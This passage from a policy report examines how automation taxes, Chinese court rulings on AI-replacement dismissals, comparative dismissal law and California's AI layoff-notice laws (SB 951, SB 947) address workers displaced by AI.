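Another argument for taxing automation doesn't depend on bias in the tax code. Workers are customers too, so a company that replaces them with AI reduces other companies' sales as well as its own. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this effect in an industry with several identical firms. The example below applies the paper's proportions to a wage of $100,000, chosen to make the amounts easier to follow.

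| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of competing firms | 7 |
| L | Jobs at each firm | 1,000 |
| w | Wage for each job | $100,000 |
| c | Cost of AI for each job | $30,000 |
| s = w − c | Saving from automating a job | $70,000 |
| λ | Share of income that workers spend on the industry's products | 50% |
| η | Share of lost wages replaced by new jobs or benefits | 30% |
| ℓ = λ(1 − η)w | Sales the industry loses for each automated job | $35,000 |
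| k | How quickly automation gets harder | $100,000 |
| α | Share of its jobs that a firm automates | To be found |

Firms automate the easiest jobs first. When a firm has automated a share α of its jobs, fitting AI into the next one costs kα. The firm keeps the whole saving s, but the seven firms split the lost sales equally, so it bears only ℓ/N of them, or $5,000. It stops when the next job would bring no further gain:

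s − ℓ/N − kα = 0

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k = ($70,000 − $5,000)/$100,000 = 65%

If the seven firms decided together to maximise their combined profit, they would count the full loss of $35,000:

s − ℓ − kα = 0

α = (s − ℓ)/k = ($70,000 − $35,000)/$100,000 = 35%

Subtracting the second share from the first gives the excess automation:

(s − ℓ/N)/k − (s − ℓ)/k = ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k = 30 percentage points

Each firm therefore automates 650 jobs, although all seven would be better off if they each stopped at 350. Compared with no automation, each firm's profit rises by about $1.6 million, but it would have risen by $6.1 million if they had all stopped at 350. Workers' total income falls by 45.5%, whereas it would have fallen by 24.5% with the lower limit.

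A firm can't avoid this problem by foreseeing it. If it stopped at 350 jobs, it would still lose sales because of its six rivals' layoffs, and it would give up some of its own savings. Automating 65% is its best choice whatever the others do, so a voluntary agreement would break down. A binding contract covering every firm could work in principle, much like the dock employers' port-wide contracts.

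### Why a basic income drops out of the condition

In the model, a UBI adds a fixed amount to the industry's sales, because people receive it whether or not they have a job. A firm gets its share of those sales however many workers it replaces, so the UBI raises its profit without changing the gain from automating one more job. A tax on profits doesn't change how many jobs the firm automates either. If the government takes a fifth of all profits, the level of automation that was most profitable before the tax is still the most profitable after it.

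A tax of τ on each automated job, by contrast, enters the condition directly:

s − τ − ℓ/N − kα = 0

The ideal tax equals the loss a firm imposes on its rivals, ℓ(1 − 1/N). In the example, this is $30,000 a job. It would reduce automation to 35% but double the cost of the AI. Casar's 3% tax would add $900 a job and reduce automation by less than one percentage point. If the model is right, his tax is far too low to save many jobs directly, so most of the benefit would have to come from spending the revenue.

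Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that their result applies only to the payment in their model, not to every kind of UBI. A UBI still raises living standards, and they see it as a complement to an automation tax. Payments that go only to displaced workers, such as wage insurance, do reduce excess automation, because they raise η and so replace more of the lost spending. A UBI funded by a tax on automated jobs would also come with less automation, but the tax would cause the reduction.

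### How well the model fits software and translation

The assumption that workers spend half their income on their own industry's products is the one that fits programmers and translators worst. Translators buy hardly any translations. If that share, λ, were 2% instead of 50%, the excess would fall from 30 percentage points to 1.2. Layoffs reduce demand even less for exporters, since a software firm in Bangalore that works for American banks loses almost no customers when it lays off Indian programmers.

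Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas respond that a model of one industry understates the problem, because laid-off workers also spend less on everything else. But a central bank can respond to a loss spread across the whole economy by cutting interest rates, and their model leaves this out. If owners spent half of their profits on the industry's products, the excess would fall only from 30 points to about 26.

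Falling prices are a more serious difficulty. In the basic model, firms produce and sell as much as before, so weaker demand lowers prices. Firms lose and their customers gain, but the calculation counts only profits and wages in dollars, not what those dollars buy. In a later version, AI also raises output, and firms automate even more as they compete for market share. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that, in this version, their measure understates the benefit of cheaper products, so the extra automation doesn't necessarily leave people worse off overall. For example, the model doesn't count the benefit to someone who can now afford to have a medical letter translated.

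New kinds of work would also shrink the problem. The example assumes that displaced workers recover only 30% of their lost wages. The Ohio study of mass layoffs found long-run earnings losses of 22%, which would mean recovering 78%. At that rate, the excess would be about 9 points. The excess would disappear if displaced workers found jobs that paid just as well. If the new jobs paid better, firms would automate too little, and the best policy in the model would be a subsidy.

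So far the trap is a theoretical possibility. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for industries with many competing firms where profits fall during mass layoffs, since technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits. They say displacement isn't yet large enough for this to be visible.

### Slowing automation while workers adjust

Two other economics papers support a temporary tax for reasons that don't depend on lost sales. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi (2025) point out that displaced workers often can't borrow enough to live on while they move to another occupation. These workers badly need income before the gains from automation arrive, but firms ignore that need when deciding how fast to automate. Slowing automation during the transition can therefore make the economy more efficient, even if the government doesn't want to redistribute income.

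This describes many translators and programmers better than the layoff trap does. A freelancer with shrinking orders is unlikely to get a bank loan, and a recent graduate may already have student debt. A UBI doesn't affect firms' decisions in the layoff trap, but here it would address the problem directly by giving people something to live on while they retrain. If unemployment benefits or a UBI covered the transition well enough, there would be less reason to slow automation.

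João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles (2022) studied how a government should tax robots to help workers who had already committed to routine occupations. In their model, the best tax falls to zero as those workers retire, because younger people choose their occupations knowing what machines can do. Many of today's computer science graduates chose their degree before coding agents came into general use, so they resemble the paper's older workers more than its younger ones.

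### When the work can be done abroad

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that a tax in one country could push automation abroad, and suggest a border charge like those in carbon policy. Such a charge would be harder to set for AI than for carbon, because inspectors can measure a steelworks' emissions but nobody can reliably tell from a translated contract or a finished program how much of it AI produced.

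If an American publisher replaces a translator in Ohio with AI from a large American provider, Casar's tax applies. If the provider is Chinese, Congress could require it to register and pay, as many countries already do with foreign sellers of digital services. The publisher could also order the finished translation from an agency in Manila that runs a model on its own computers. Nobody would then have sold AI in the United States, so the tax would not apply. A tariff on all foreign translations would apply to the agency, but also to translators abroad who do the work themselves.

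A company could do the same at home with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Casar's bill would charge the company that deploys such a model, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). Tax officials would then have to establish why a company employs fewer people, which has already proved difficult with layoff notices.

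Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose taxing tokens where customers use them rather than where the model runs. Cloud companies would check the token counts, since providers might misreport them, and substitute average usage if the check failed. A country without AI companies could then collect tax on the AI its residents buy. But Irwin and colleagues would exempt business customers to avoid discouraging investment. Businesses buy most of the translation and programming that AI is replacing, so the tax would raise money without giving them a reason to keep their translators and programmers.

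Wossnig compared several taxes in a simulated economy that, like Britain's, imports its AI. The most durable profit from AI left the country as licence fees to foreign owners, and token, robot and corporate taxes left most of it untaxed. A tax on the revenue that AI companies earn from local customers reached this profit, and so did a withholding tax, which the government takes out of the fees before they go abroad. If a British bank paid £10 million in licence fees to an American company, a 10% withholding tax would bring in £1 million. Neither the withholding tax nor the revenue tax would apply if the bank bought a finished program from abroad. The simulation ranks the taxes under its own assumptions and doesn't forecast revenue.

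### Do people need jobs or only an income?

Casar wants to create jobs rather than pay a UBI because he believes most Americans want to work hard at something worthwhile. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on people who live without ordinary paid work. The four researchers work at Google DeepMind. Taxes like Casar's would fall on its parent company, but the paper's conclusions don't obviously serve the parent company's interests.

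Unemployment harms people's mental health and satisfaction with life by more than the lost income can explain, and the damage grows the longer they are out of work. Studies of factory closures and mass layoffs suggest that job loss causes this harm, rather than unhappy people being more likely to lose their jobs. Day-to-day mood often changes much less. Most lottery winners keep working, even after large wins, which suggests that they value work for more than the pay. But they may be a poor guide to displaced workers, because many winners already have a job they like.

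Retired people, however, are generally content without a job, provided they chose to stop. Unemployed people tend to become happier when they reach retirement age, although their income and daily routine may not change, plausibly because nobody expects a retired person to work. Volunteering and similar activities can replace some of what a job provides, such as a sense of purpose.

Chan and colleagues conclude that a UBI would be valuable but far from enough on its own. Cash trials in Germany and Ireland improved wellbeing, but nearly all the German recipients had jobs and the Irish artists had work they wanted to do, so the results don't contradict that conclusion.

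The evidence on government-created jobs is mixed. In 2001, most Gulf states employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90%. Chan and colleagues find that such jobs can keep wellbeing high, but that people come to depend on the state and turn down ordinary jobs that pay less. Casar's jobs would probably pay much less than Gulf government posts, so people should be less likely to turn down ordinary jobs for them.

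Choice also matters for Casar's programme. A developer who takes a job in elder care because nothing else is available regains colleagues and a routine, but not the occupation they chose. Early retirement on a decent income might suit a 62-year-old better. A 23-year-old who can't find a first programming job has more to gain from the programme, especially if some of its jobs are building software for schools and hospitals.

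## The Chinese rulings against dismissal for AI replacement

Chinese courts have made several employers pay for replacing a worker with AI, under a labour law that took effect in 2008. In the best-known case, a Hangzhou company dismissed a man whose work AI had taken over, and had to pay him 261,695 yuan (about $38,000) on top of the severance it had offered. These payments were far larger than Casar's tax, which would add at most $900 a year if an employer replaced a developer with a $30,000 AI system.

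Chinese companies may automate any job, but the courts have mostly refused to let them use one clause of the law to dismiss the worker who held it. The rulings are therefore narrower than the ban suggested by the headline of Swezey (2026), *Chinese court rules firms can’t lay off workers on AI grounds*.

### From a pay cut to a court award

The court identified the man only by his surname, Zhou. In November 2022, he became a quality assurance supervisor at a technology company, earning 25,000 yuan a month. According to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*, he matched users' queries with language models and filtered out illegal content and private information. *从“人机之争”到“人机协作”* (张, 沈 and colleagues, 2026), an investigation for Zhejiang Daily, adds that he had moved there from a financial company that had just set up the technology company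 as a subsidiary.

Two years later the models could do the checking without Zhou, and the company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan a month, a 40% pay cut. Zhou, who was 35 and had a mortgage and a son in nursery school, refused. In January 2025 the company dismissed him, citing reorganisation and reduced staffing needs, and offered him 311,695 yuan in compensation.

Employment disputes in China must go to arbitration before a court can hear them (Caixin Global, 2026). The arbitration panel ruled the dismissal unlawful and supported Zhou's claim for more money. The company then sued in a district court in August 2025 and lost. It appealed to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which upheld the judgment in April 2026 and published the case just before International Workers' Day.

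The exact award appears in a news item by 新闻日日睇 (2026), in *杭州某公司以AI为由裁员被判赔26万*. Lawful severance in China is one month's pay for each year of service, and an employer that dismisses someone unlawfully owes double. The published sums fit this rule exactly if the company's offer consisted of 286,695 yuan in severance and one month's salary in place of notice:

award = (2 × 286,695) − 311,695 = 261,695 yuan

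On this reading, Zhou was due a total of 573,390 yuan, or about 23 months' pay. That would mean his earlier years at the parent company counted, since he had worked at the subsidiary for only a little over two years.

### Why adopting AI was not a "major change"

The company relied on Article 40(3) of the Labour Contract Law, which China Justice Observer publishes in English. It lets an employer dismiss a worker if the objective circumstances on which the contract was based have changed greatly, the change makes the contract impossible to carry out, and the two sides have consulted without agreeing on new terms. The employer must pay severance and give either 30 days' notice or an extra month's pay.

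The Hangzhou court rejected the company's case on every point. A major change typically means an event such as a relocation or a merger. WYSU's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) quotes the court's finding that the company had not shown "negative circumstances such as business downsizing or operational difficulties". The company also had not proved that the contract was impossible to perform. According to China Daily, the court held that any reassignment must be negotiated fairly and that a 40% pay cut was unreasonable. If the offer did not have to be reasonable, an employer could propose a post that nobody would accept and treat the refusal as a failed consultation.

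The rulings in an earlier Beijing case explain more fully why AI fails the test. Liu, the employee, had collected map data by hand since July 2009. In early 2024 his employer switched to automated collection with AI and closed his department, and at the end of the year it dismissed him under the same clause. An arbitration panel and two courts ruled for Liu. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), they reasoned that a major change must be unforeseeable and outside the employer's control, such as a natural disaster or a change in the law that forces a factory to move. They found that this company had chosen to adopt AI to compete, and that by dismissing Liu it had shifted onto him the risk of technological change, which any business should expect.

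The argument that employers control the switch to AI is stronger than the argument that they could have foreseen it. Hardly anyone hiring a map surveyor in 2009 could have predicted that AI would do the job 15 years later. Control is also debatable, because a company whose rivals all use AI may have to adopt it or close. But the employer still decides when to switch and keeps the savings, which is a fair reason to make it pay for the consequences.

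A third case suggests that adopting AI could one day meet the test. A Guangzhou company abolished the post of a graphic designer named Wei after adopting an AI drawing tool. The arbitration panel sided with the company, but two courts reversed its decision and awarded Wei about 35,000 yuan more (许, 2026, *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿*). The company still employed designers to run whole projects and couldn't prove that it had discussed such a post with Wei, who said he would have taken it.

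In *“岗位被AI取代”不是违法解雇的挡箭牌！广州法院判了* (赵, 2026), Chen Shiyuan, the Guangzhou judge, says that no single answer covers every case of AI replacement. She says courts should examine whether AI's takeover of a particular job was irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. They should also check whether the work has gone permanently, and whether training or a transfer could save the contract. Better models will make it easier for employers to prove that the work has gone, but an employer who hires a programmer in 2026 will find it hard to argue later that AI's takeover of the job was unforeseeable.

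The employer also has to prove that AI was the cause. In Yantai, a company dismissed a cashier named Kang in 2024 after nine years, saying its finance software had made the post unnecessary. 水母网's *借口岗位被智能系统替代辞退员工 法院：用人单位构成违法解除劳动合同* (2026) reports that the company's documents showed how it decided to reorganise, but not that the software directly led to the loss of Kang's post. The company had also judged Kang unfit for its vacancies before the talks began. It had to pay another 78,000 yuan.

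A Chinese employer that blames AI for a dismissal takes on a burden of proof, whereas with benefits for workers displaced by AI, the applicant has to show why the work disappeared. The employer may lose the case even if it meets that burden, which gives it another reason not to mention AI.

### How Chinese employers can still replace people

An employer can win such a case if it offered the worker an equally good job. L&E Global's *China* (2026) describes the case of Gui, a data analyst in Shanghai whose employer introduced software that did most of his work. The company repeatedly offered him a store-management post of the same rank and pay, with training. He refused, and the company dismissed him in May 2017. The court accepted that the software had caused a major change and that the offer was reasonable. L&E Global, an alliance of employment law firms, considers Shanghai's courts slightly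 more lenient on this question than those elsewhere.

An employer without a comparable post to offer can negotiate a departure under Article 36, or let a fixed-term contract expire and pay ordinary severance. The rulings strengthen workers' position in negotiations. Zhou's company would have saved money by settling for anything less than 573,390 yuan, and he would have gained by accepting anything above the original 311,695.

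Article 41 goes further and lists "major technological updating" as a ground for mass redundancies, meaning those that affect at least 20 people or 10% of the staff. The employer must first try to change the workers' contracts, then consult the union or the whole workforce 30 days ahead and file its plan with the labour authorities. If it hires again within six months, it must give priority to the people it dismissed. A large company may therefore find it easier to justify replacing 20 quality checkers with AI than replacing one.

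Zhou won compensation, although the law also lets an unlawfully dismissed worker demand the job back if the contract can still continue. Few people would want to return to an employer they had fought for more than a year. The compensation is also a weak deterrent. Breaking the law cost Zhou's company about ten and a half months of his salary, which it would recover within a year if the AI cost little to run.

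Chinese courts aren't bound by earlier rulings the way American or English courts are bound by those of higher courts, although Caixin Global describes this ruling as a key precedent. A senior court publishes a "typical case" to show other judges how it thinks they should decide similar disputes, but lower courts are expected to take account only of the "guiding cases" that the Supreme People's Court selects. 张 and colleagues found only 12 disputes over AI replacement in the national database of judgments. Zhang (2026), in *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws*, reports growing demand for clearer rules. China's cabinet, the State Council, said in May that it was working on comprehensive legislation.

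Eli Friedman, who studies labour at Cornell University, says in Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) that the Chinese state lacks the capacity or interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously. Even after winning, Zhou may struggle to find similar work, because many technology companies consider 35 too old.

### The same dismissal in other countries

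Le Recul's *En Chine, licencier un salarié remplacé par l'IA est illégal* observes that French law treats Zhou's situation almost the opposite way. French law lists technological change among the economic grounds for dismissal, even if the employer isn't losing money. But the employer must first try to adapt the employee's skills and look for another post within the company or its group.

Spanish law allows dismissal for "technical" causes, with 20 days' pay for each year of service. Fierro Rodríguez (2026) therefore says in *Una sentencia china no exportable sobre despido e inteligencia artificial* that the Chinese ruling can't be exported. But Spanish judges have reached similar results. In 2019 a labour court in Las Palmas ruled against a company that had replaced an office worker with a software robot, reasoning that saving money through automation did not by itself justify the dismissal.

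In Germany, courts rarely question an employer's decision to automate, but they check whether the work has really gone and whether the employee could fill a vacancy. Employees in all but the smallest firms can also elect a works council. In companies with more than 20 employees, the employer must negotiate with the council before making a major change such as introducing fundamentally new working methods. The council can't veto the change, but it can usually insist on a social plan, which sets out severance and retraining for the people affected. If the two sides can't agree on the terms, a conciliation committee decides them. Dismissing one quality checker would not trigger a social plan, but closing a whole department might.

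In most of the United States, Zhou's employer could have dismissed him without a reason and would have owed him no payment unless his contract promised one. The table shows the usual minimum payment for a dismissed employee with ten years' service. Collective agreements often provide more, and China caps the payment for high earners.

| Country | Can an employer dismiss someone because AI does the work? | Payment if lawful | Remedy if unlawful |
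|---|---|---|---|
| China | Rarely, under the recent rulings | 10 months' pay | 20 months' pay, or the job back |
| France | Yes, after trying to retrain and redeploy | 2.5 months' pay | Usually another 3 to 10 months' pay |
| Spain | Yes, with proof of a technical cause | About 6.5 months' pay | About 11 months' pay in all, or the job back |
| Germany | Yes, if the work has gone and no suitable post is free | No general right, but often about 5 months' pay by agreement | The job back, or a settlement |
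| United States, except Montana | Yes, without giving a reason | Nothing | No general claim |

Guang Li, a lawyer at Taylor Wessing in Munich, told Michigan Public that Chinese law is in some respects even more protective than German law. The table supports this on the size of the payment, but German employees have a better chance of keeping their jobs, because a court that finds a dismissal invalid normally treats the contract as never having ended.

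### What dismissal protection does to employment and productivity

The Chinese cases cannot show whether such rulings save jobs overall, because an employer that expects to lose in court may hire fewer people. The best evidence on this comes from American state courts, which began to make exceptions to at-will employment in the 1970s and 1980s. Under the "implied contract" exception, for example, an employee could sue if a staff handbook had promised that the company dismissed people only for good cause.

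Because states adopted these exceptions at different times, David Autor, John Donohue and Stewart Schwab could compare states with and without them. In a 2006 paper, they found that the implied-contract exception reduced state employment rates by 0.8 to 1.7%. In the short run, it hurt women, young people and less-skilled workers most. Over time, the harm shifted toward older and better-educated workers, who were most likely to sue. The other two exceptions they studied had no clear effect on employment or wages.

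One of those two, the "good faith" exception, stops employers from dismissing people to avoid paying them what they have earned. In 2007, Autor, William Kerr and Adriana Kugler examined its effects on businesses. After courts adopted it, employers hired and dismissed fewer people, and fewer new firms opened. Factories used more capital per worker, and their total factor productivity (the output from a given amount of labour and capital) fell.

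That combination would make sense if employers bought machines to avoid hiring people they couldn't easily dismiss. But the economists also found strong employment growth after the change, which the theory doesn't predict, and they called their results "suggestive but tentative". These exceptions are much weaker than Chinese or French dismissal law, so the studies can't show how large a stronger law's effects would be.

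### Whether protection slows or speeds automation

International studies have found both lower and higher robot adoption where workers have more protection. Silvio Traverso, Massimiliano Vatiero and Enrico Zaninotto compared 19 Western countries between 2006 and 2016 and found that those with stricter dismissal rules adopted fewer industrial robots. Giorgio Presidente, using a sample that included developing countries, found more robots where institutions favoured workers, especially in industries with large investments that a strike could leave idle. Presidente's measure covers workers' power more broadly, and powerful unions give employers a reason to automate even where dismissal is easy.

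Gilbert Cette, Jimmy Lopez and Jacques Mairesse studied 14 rich countries from 1988 to 2007 and found that stricter job protection went with more ordinary machinery per worker but less spending on research and, to a smaller extent, on information technology. One possible reason is that new software tends to benefit a company only after it reorganises its staff, which dismissal rules make harder.

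Firing costs reduce the gain from replacing a current employee, because the employer must pay that person to leave. They also make a machine more attractive than a new employee, because an employer can scrap a machine without going to court. Industrial robots require a large initial investment, which discourages employers from trying them, but an AI subscription requires little, and a company can cancel it the next month. Strong dismissal protection is therefore likely to slow the replacement of current software and translation staff and speed up the loss of openings for new staff. This prediction is inferred from older technology and needs testing against hiring data from countries with strict dismissal laws.

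The closest parallel is in German factories, where Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen, Jens Suedekum and Nicole Woessner followed workers as industrial robots spread. Existing workers became more likely to stay with their employer, often in a new and better job at the same plant. Manufacturing employment fell mainly because factories hired fewer young people, while new jobs in services offset the loss. Dismissal law was probably only one cause, along with works councils and a shortage of skilled workers, but critics of job protection expect this division between existing workers and new entrants.

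### What the trade-off costs a beginner

The size of the disincentive to hire depends on how the law sets severance. In China it grows with service, so a lawful dismissal costs one month's pay for every 12 months worked and an unlawful one costs two:

expected cost, as a share of wages = chance of dismissal × (months of severance per year ÷ 12)

An employer who sees a 50% chance of replacing a new programmer with AI would expect to pay an extra 4.2% of the programmer's wages if the dismissal is lawful, and 8.3% if it isn't. The higher figure is close to the 7.65% that American employers pay in payroll tax. An expense of that size would deter some employers from hiring, but it probably affects hiring less than the belief that AI will soon do the job. Employers also face legal fees and a year of uncertainty, which are harder on small firms.

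The same formula gives little protection to beginners who have a job. If a dismissed worker's earnings stayed 22% below the old salary, as in the Ohio study of mass layoffs, Zhou's 23 months' pay would cover the loss for almost nine years. A programmer with two years' service would get four months' pay, enough for about a year and a half. A graduate who hasn't been hired gets nothing, and nearly one in six Chinese people aged 16 to 24 couldn't find a job in June 2026. A recruiter at a large internet company told 张 and colleagues that employers now prefer experienced staff who use AI, and leave basic coding and data entry to the software.

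Employers facing strict rules also tend to hire beginners on temporary contracts. Spain protected permanent employees well for decades, but for much of the 1990s and 2000s around a third of all employees were on temporary contracts, which ended first when orders fell.

### The case for making employers pay

Defenders of dismissal protection reply that job security makes workers more productive. An employee has less reason to learn a company's unusual payroll system, a skill worth little elsewhere, if the company can dismiss them at any time. Michèle Belot, Jan Boone and Jan van Ours showed in a 2007 model that some protection can raise both output and welfare for this reason, though too much lowers them. Viral Acharya, Ramin Baghai and Krishnamurthy Subramanian found that American states produced more patents after adopting wrongful-dismissal laws, particularly the good-faith exception. They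 argue that employees take more risks on new ideas when the employer can't dismiss them to avoid sharing the rewards.

A French tax meant to protect older workers from dismissal encouraged firms to invest in the older workers they had but discouraged them from hiring others. From 1987 to 2008, employers who dismissed workers over 50 had to pay the tax into the unemployment insurance fund. Pierre-Jean Messe and Bénédicte Rouland found that when the government raised it for larger firms in 1999, those firms trained more of their workers in their late forties. But Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Béatrice Sédillot found that after an earlier reform exempted workers hired after the age of 50, unemployed people over 50 found jobs more easily.

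Training helps only if it leads to work that AI won't soon be able to do. A company could teach Zhou to supervise AI agents instead of checking single answers, but that job might also disappear within two years. Still, an employer that has to pay for dismissals has a reason to look for the next suitable job before it buys the software. It also knows its own plans better than its employees do.

The other defence is about fairness. Shi Guoqiang, the Hangzhou judge in Zhou's case, said that capital and employees should share the gains from technology. In a related economic argument, Olivier Blanchard and Jean Tirole said in 2008 that companies dismiss too many people when the public pays the resulting unemployment benefits. They proposed a layoff tax paid into the unemployment fund. The fund could then support people according to how long they are out of work, whereas Chinese severance depends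 on how long they had the job.

A layoff tax would still discourage some hiring, and neither it nor severance would apply when a client stops sending work to a freelancer. 张 and colleagues spoke to Guo, a subtitle translator at a film company in Guangdong, who used to correct AI drafts until the company had AI do that too. As an employee, she could use the reasoning in Wei's case to demand another post or double severance, but a freelancer doing the same work could not. This gives film companies a reason to use freelancers instead. Li Qiang, a vice-president of the recruitment company Zhaopin, expects that Chinese companies may eventually keep full-time staff in only about 40% of posts.

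## California's notice law and other rules for disclosing AI layoffs

From January 2027, California's SB 951 will require employers to tell workers and the state when AI is a reason for a mass layoff. This is a much lighter rule than in China, where courts have made employers pay for dismissing workers whose jobs were taken over by AI. SB 951 doesn't forbid any layoff or require severance, so its effect depends on what workers and officials do with the information.

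### How SB 951 shrank

State senator Eloise Gómez Reyes introduced the bill in February 2026, and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it. The bill was much stronger at first, according to the official summaries of its successive versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). The original version would have required employers to give 90 days' notice before AI or other automation displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was smaller, and barred them from discharging those workers during the 90 days without good cause. At employers with more than 100 workers, those displaced would have had first claim on other jobs. Employers would also have had to report when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI.

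Legislators soon shortened the notice to 60 days, and in June they raised the threshold to 50 workers. The bill then still counted independent contractors who had worked for a business for at least six of the previous twelve months. In July, the Assembly's privacy committee moved the layoff rules into Cal/WARN, California's existing notice law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026) explains that two sets of rules would have caused confusion. For example, a college that replaced both staff and contractors with software would have had to send them different notices and inform different local officials. The move solved that problem, but it also removed the coverage of contractors, the first claim on other posts and the limit on discharges.

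The duty to report an end to hiring lasted a little longer, but legislators replaced it with a state study before the final votes on 31 August. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 951 on 30 September, along with several other bills on AI at work. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) declared victory and called the package the strongest in the country, though it described SB 951 itself only as giving workers additional information about layoffs caused by AI.

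### What employers must disclose

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), keeps California's existing notice requirements. They apply to workplaces that have employed at least 75 people in the past 12 months. The employer must give 60 days' notice before it lays off 50 or more employees within 30 days, closes the site or moves it at least 100 miles.

If AI or other automation caused the layoff "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing jobs, SB 951 also requires the notice to carry the words "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top. The notice must give the number, occupations and locations of the jobs lost substantially to automation, the tasks the technology will take over, and the type of technology. An earlier draft would also have required employers to name the company that developed or sold it. The state's employment department will publish summaries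 of the notices and quarterly totals.

The act sets no start date, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027 under California's general rule. Giella gives July 2027, but that is the date for SB 947, another law Newsom signed the same day.

The employment law firm Littler points out in *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) that the penalties haven't changed. An employer that gives no notice owes each worker up to 60 days' back pay, about $22,000 for a developer on the median salary, plus some medical costs. It also faces a fine of up to $500 a day, which it can avoid by paying the workers within three weeks. SB 951 sets no separate penalty for a notice that arrives on time but leaves out AI, and it is unclear whether a court would treat such a notice as invalid.

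### SB 947 and firing decisions made by software

SB 947 regulates software that helps managers decide whom to discipline or fire; it does not ban replacing people with AI. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on such software. An employer that relies primarily on it must have a person check the result against other evidence, such as the employee's work or a supervisor's evaluation, and must tell the employee that software was involved. Each violation carries a $500 penalty.

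SB 947 doesn't apply if a company's managers decide to replace ten in-house translators with a translation model, because people made the decision. It does apply if the company fires one translator because a program scored that person's output as too slow, even if another human takes over the work. The bill's author, Jerry McNerney, said of such systems that "we just want them to be used with human oversight", according to Capitol Weekly's *Shaping AI’s effect on employment in California*.

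California also restricts replacing workers with AI in a few occupations. The California Federation of Labor Unions lists two laws from earlier in September. One prohibits the state university system from replacing its faculty with AI, and the other requires public-school employees and contractors to be people. A third law requires businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request, which should preserve some call-centre jobs. The federation lists no similar law for programmers or translators.

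### New York, Connecticut and Congress

In 2025, New York added a question about automation to its layoff notice form. Employers must indicate on the form whether technology contributed to the cuts, but in much less detail than California's form will require. New York already required longer notice than California, generally 90 days, and a layoff of 25 people can trigger the requirement if they make up a third of the site's workforce.

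Giella reports that no New York notice cited AI in the first year. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that opposed SB 951, counted more than 160 notices over a similar period. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer Giella interviewed, blames the absence of AI citations on unclear guidance about what counts as an AI layoff and whether employers have to answer. He said the checkbox will mean little until the guidance is clearer.

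Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers that file layoff notices to disclose whether the layoffs are connected to AI or another technological change. The requirement is part of Public Act 26-15, which is mainly a law on AI transparency.

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version in June 2026. Under the bill, companies and federal agencies would report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the totals. They would also report on retraining, new hires and jobs left unfilled because of AI. Both versions will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes one first.

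| Measure | Status | Smallest layoff covered | Would it record jobs left unfilled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 951 | Starts January 2027 | 50 people at a site with at least 75 | No, but the state must study hiring |
| New York, question on the layoff form | In use since 2025 | 25 people, if they are a third of the site | No |
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | In force since October 2026 | 50 people, if they are a third of the site | No |
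| Federal Clarity Act | Not passed | No minimum | Yes |

The thresholds make a practical difference. A software company that lays off 60 of the 200 people at one site must give notice in California. It need not in New York or Connecticut, because 60 is only 30% of the site. (Both states also cover much larger layoffs whatever their share of the workforce.)

### How could anyone prove that AI was the cause?

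Imagine that the software company's sales have fallen and that it has also started using coding agents. To determine AI's part in the layoff, someone would have to know how many people the company would have dismissed without the agents:

layoffs due to AI = actual layoffs − layoffs that would have happened without AI

If a company cuts 60 jobs and would have cut 40 because of falling sales alone, AI accounts for the other 20. But nobody observes how many jobs the company would have cut without AI, and its managers may not know. Economists estimate that number by comparing many firms or occupations, which a company filling in a form can't do. SB 951 also doesn't define "substantial part", so it is unclear whether 20 jobs out of 60 would be enough.

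The Silicon Valley Leadership Group made a similar argument against the June version, which covered only layoffs caused "in whole" by AI. It said this was "nearly impossible to establish" because companies usually cut jobs for several reasons. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed and widened the test to layoffs caused in substantial part by AI, so the group's objection helped broaden the law. Employers will still have to use their judgment when answering.

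The wording excludes some cuts that newspapers call AI layoffs. The committee says Oracle laid off about 30,000 people in March 2026 to help pay for AI data centres. If their work stopped or colleagues took it over, AI didn't replace them in the law's sense. The layoffs at the payments company Block are a clearer case of replacement, because Jack Dorsey cut about 40% of the staff while saying that business was strong and that AI tools allowed smaller teams.

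Employers may also misstate the cause on purpose. The committee cites a survey of 1,000 American hiring managers by Resume.org, a careers site, in which 59% admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". The survey is not very rigorous, but its result fits the fact that the Challenger count includes many AI layoffs while New York's notices include none.

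The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 951 and SB 947 over compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The Chamber also wanted legislators to wait for a review of Cal/WARN that Newsom had ordered in May. Employers had a reasonable complaint about the early versions, which would have imposed more duties for an AI layoff than for an equally large layoff caused by falling sales. The cost argument is much weaker against the final act, which requires employers to add a few facts to a form they already have to send.

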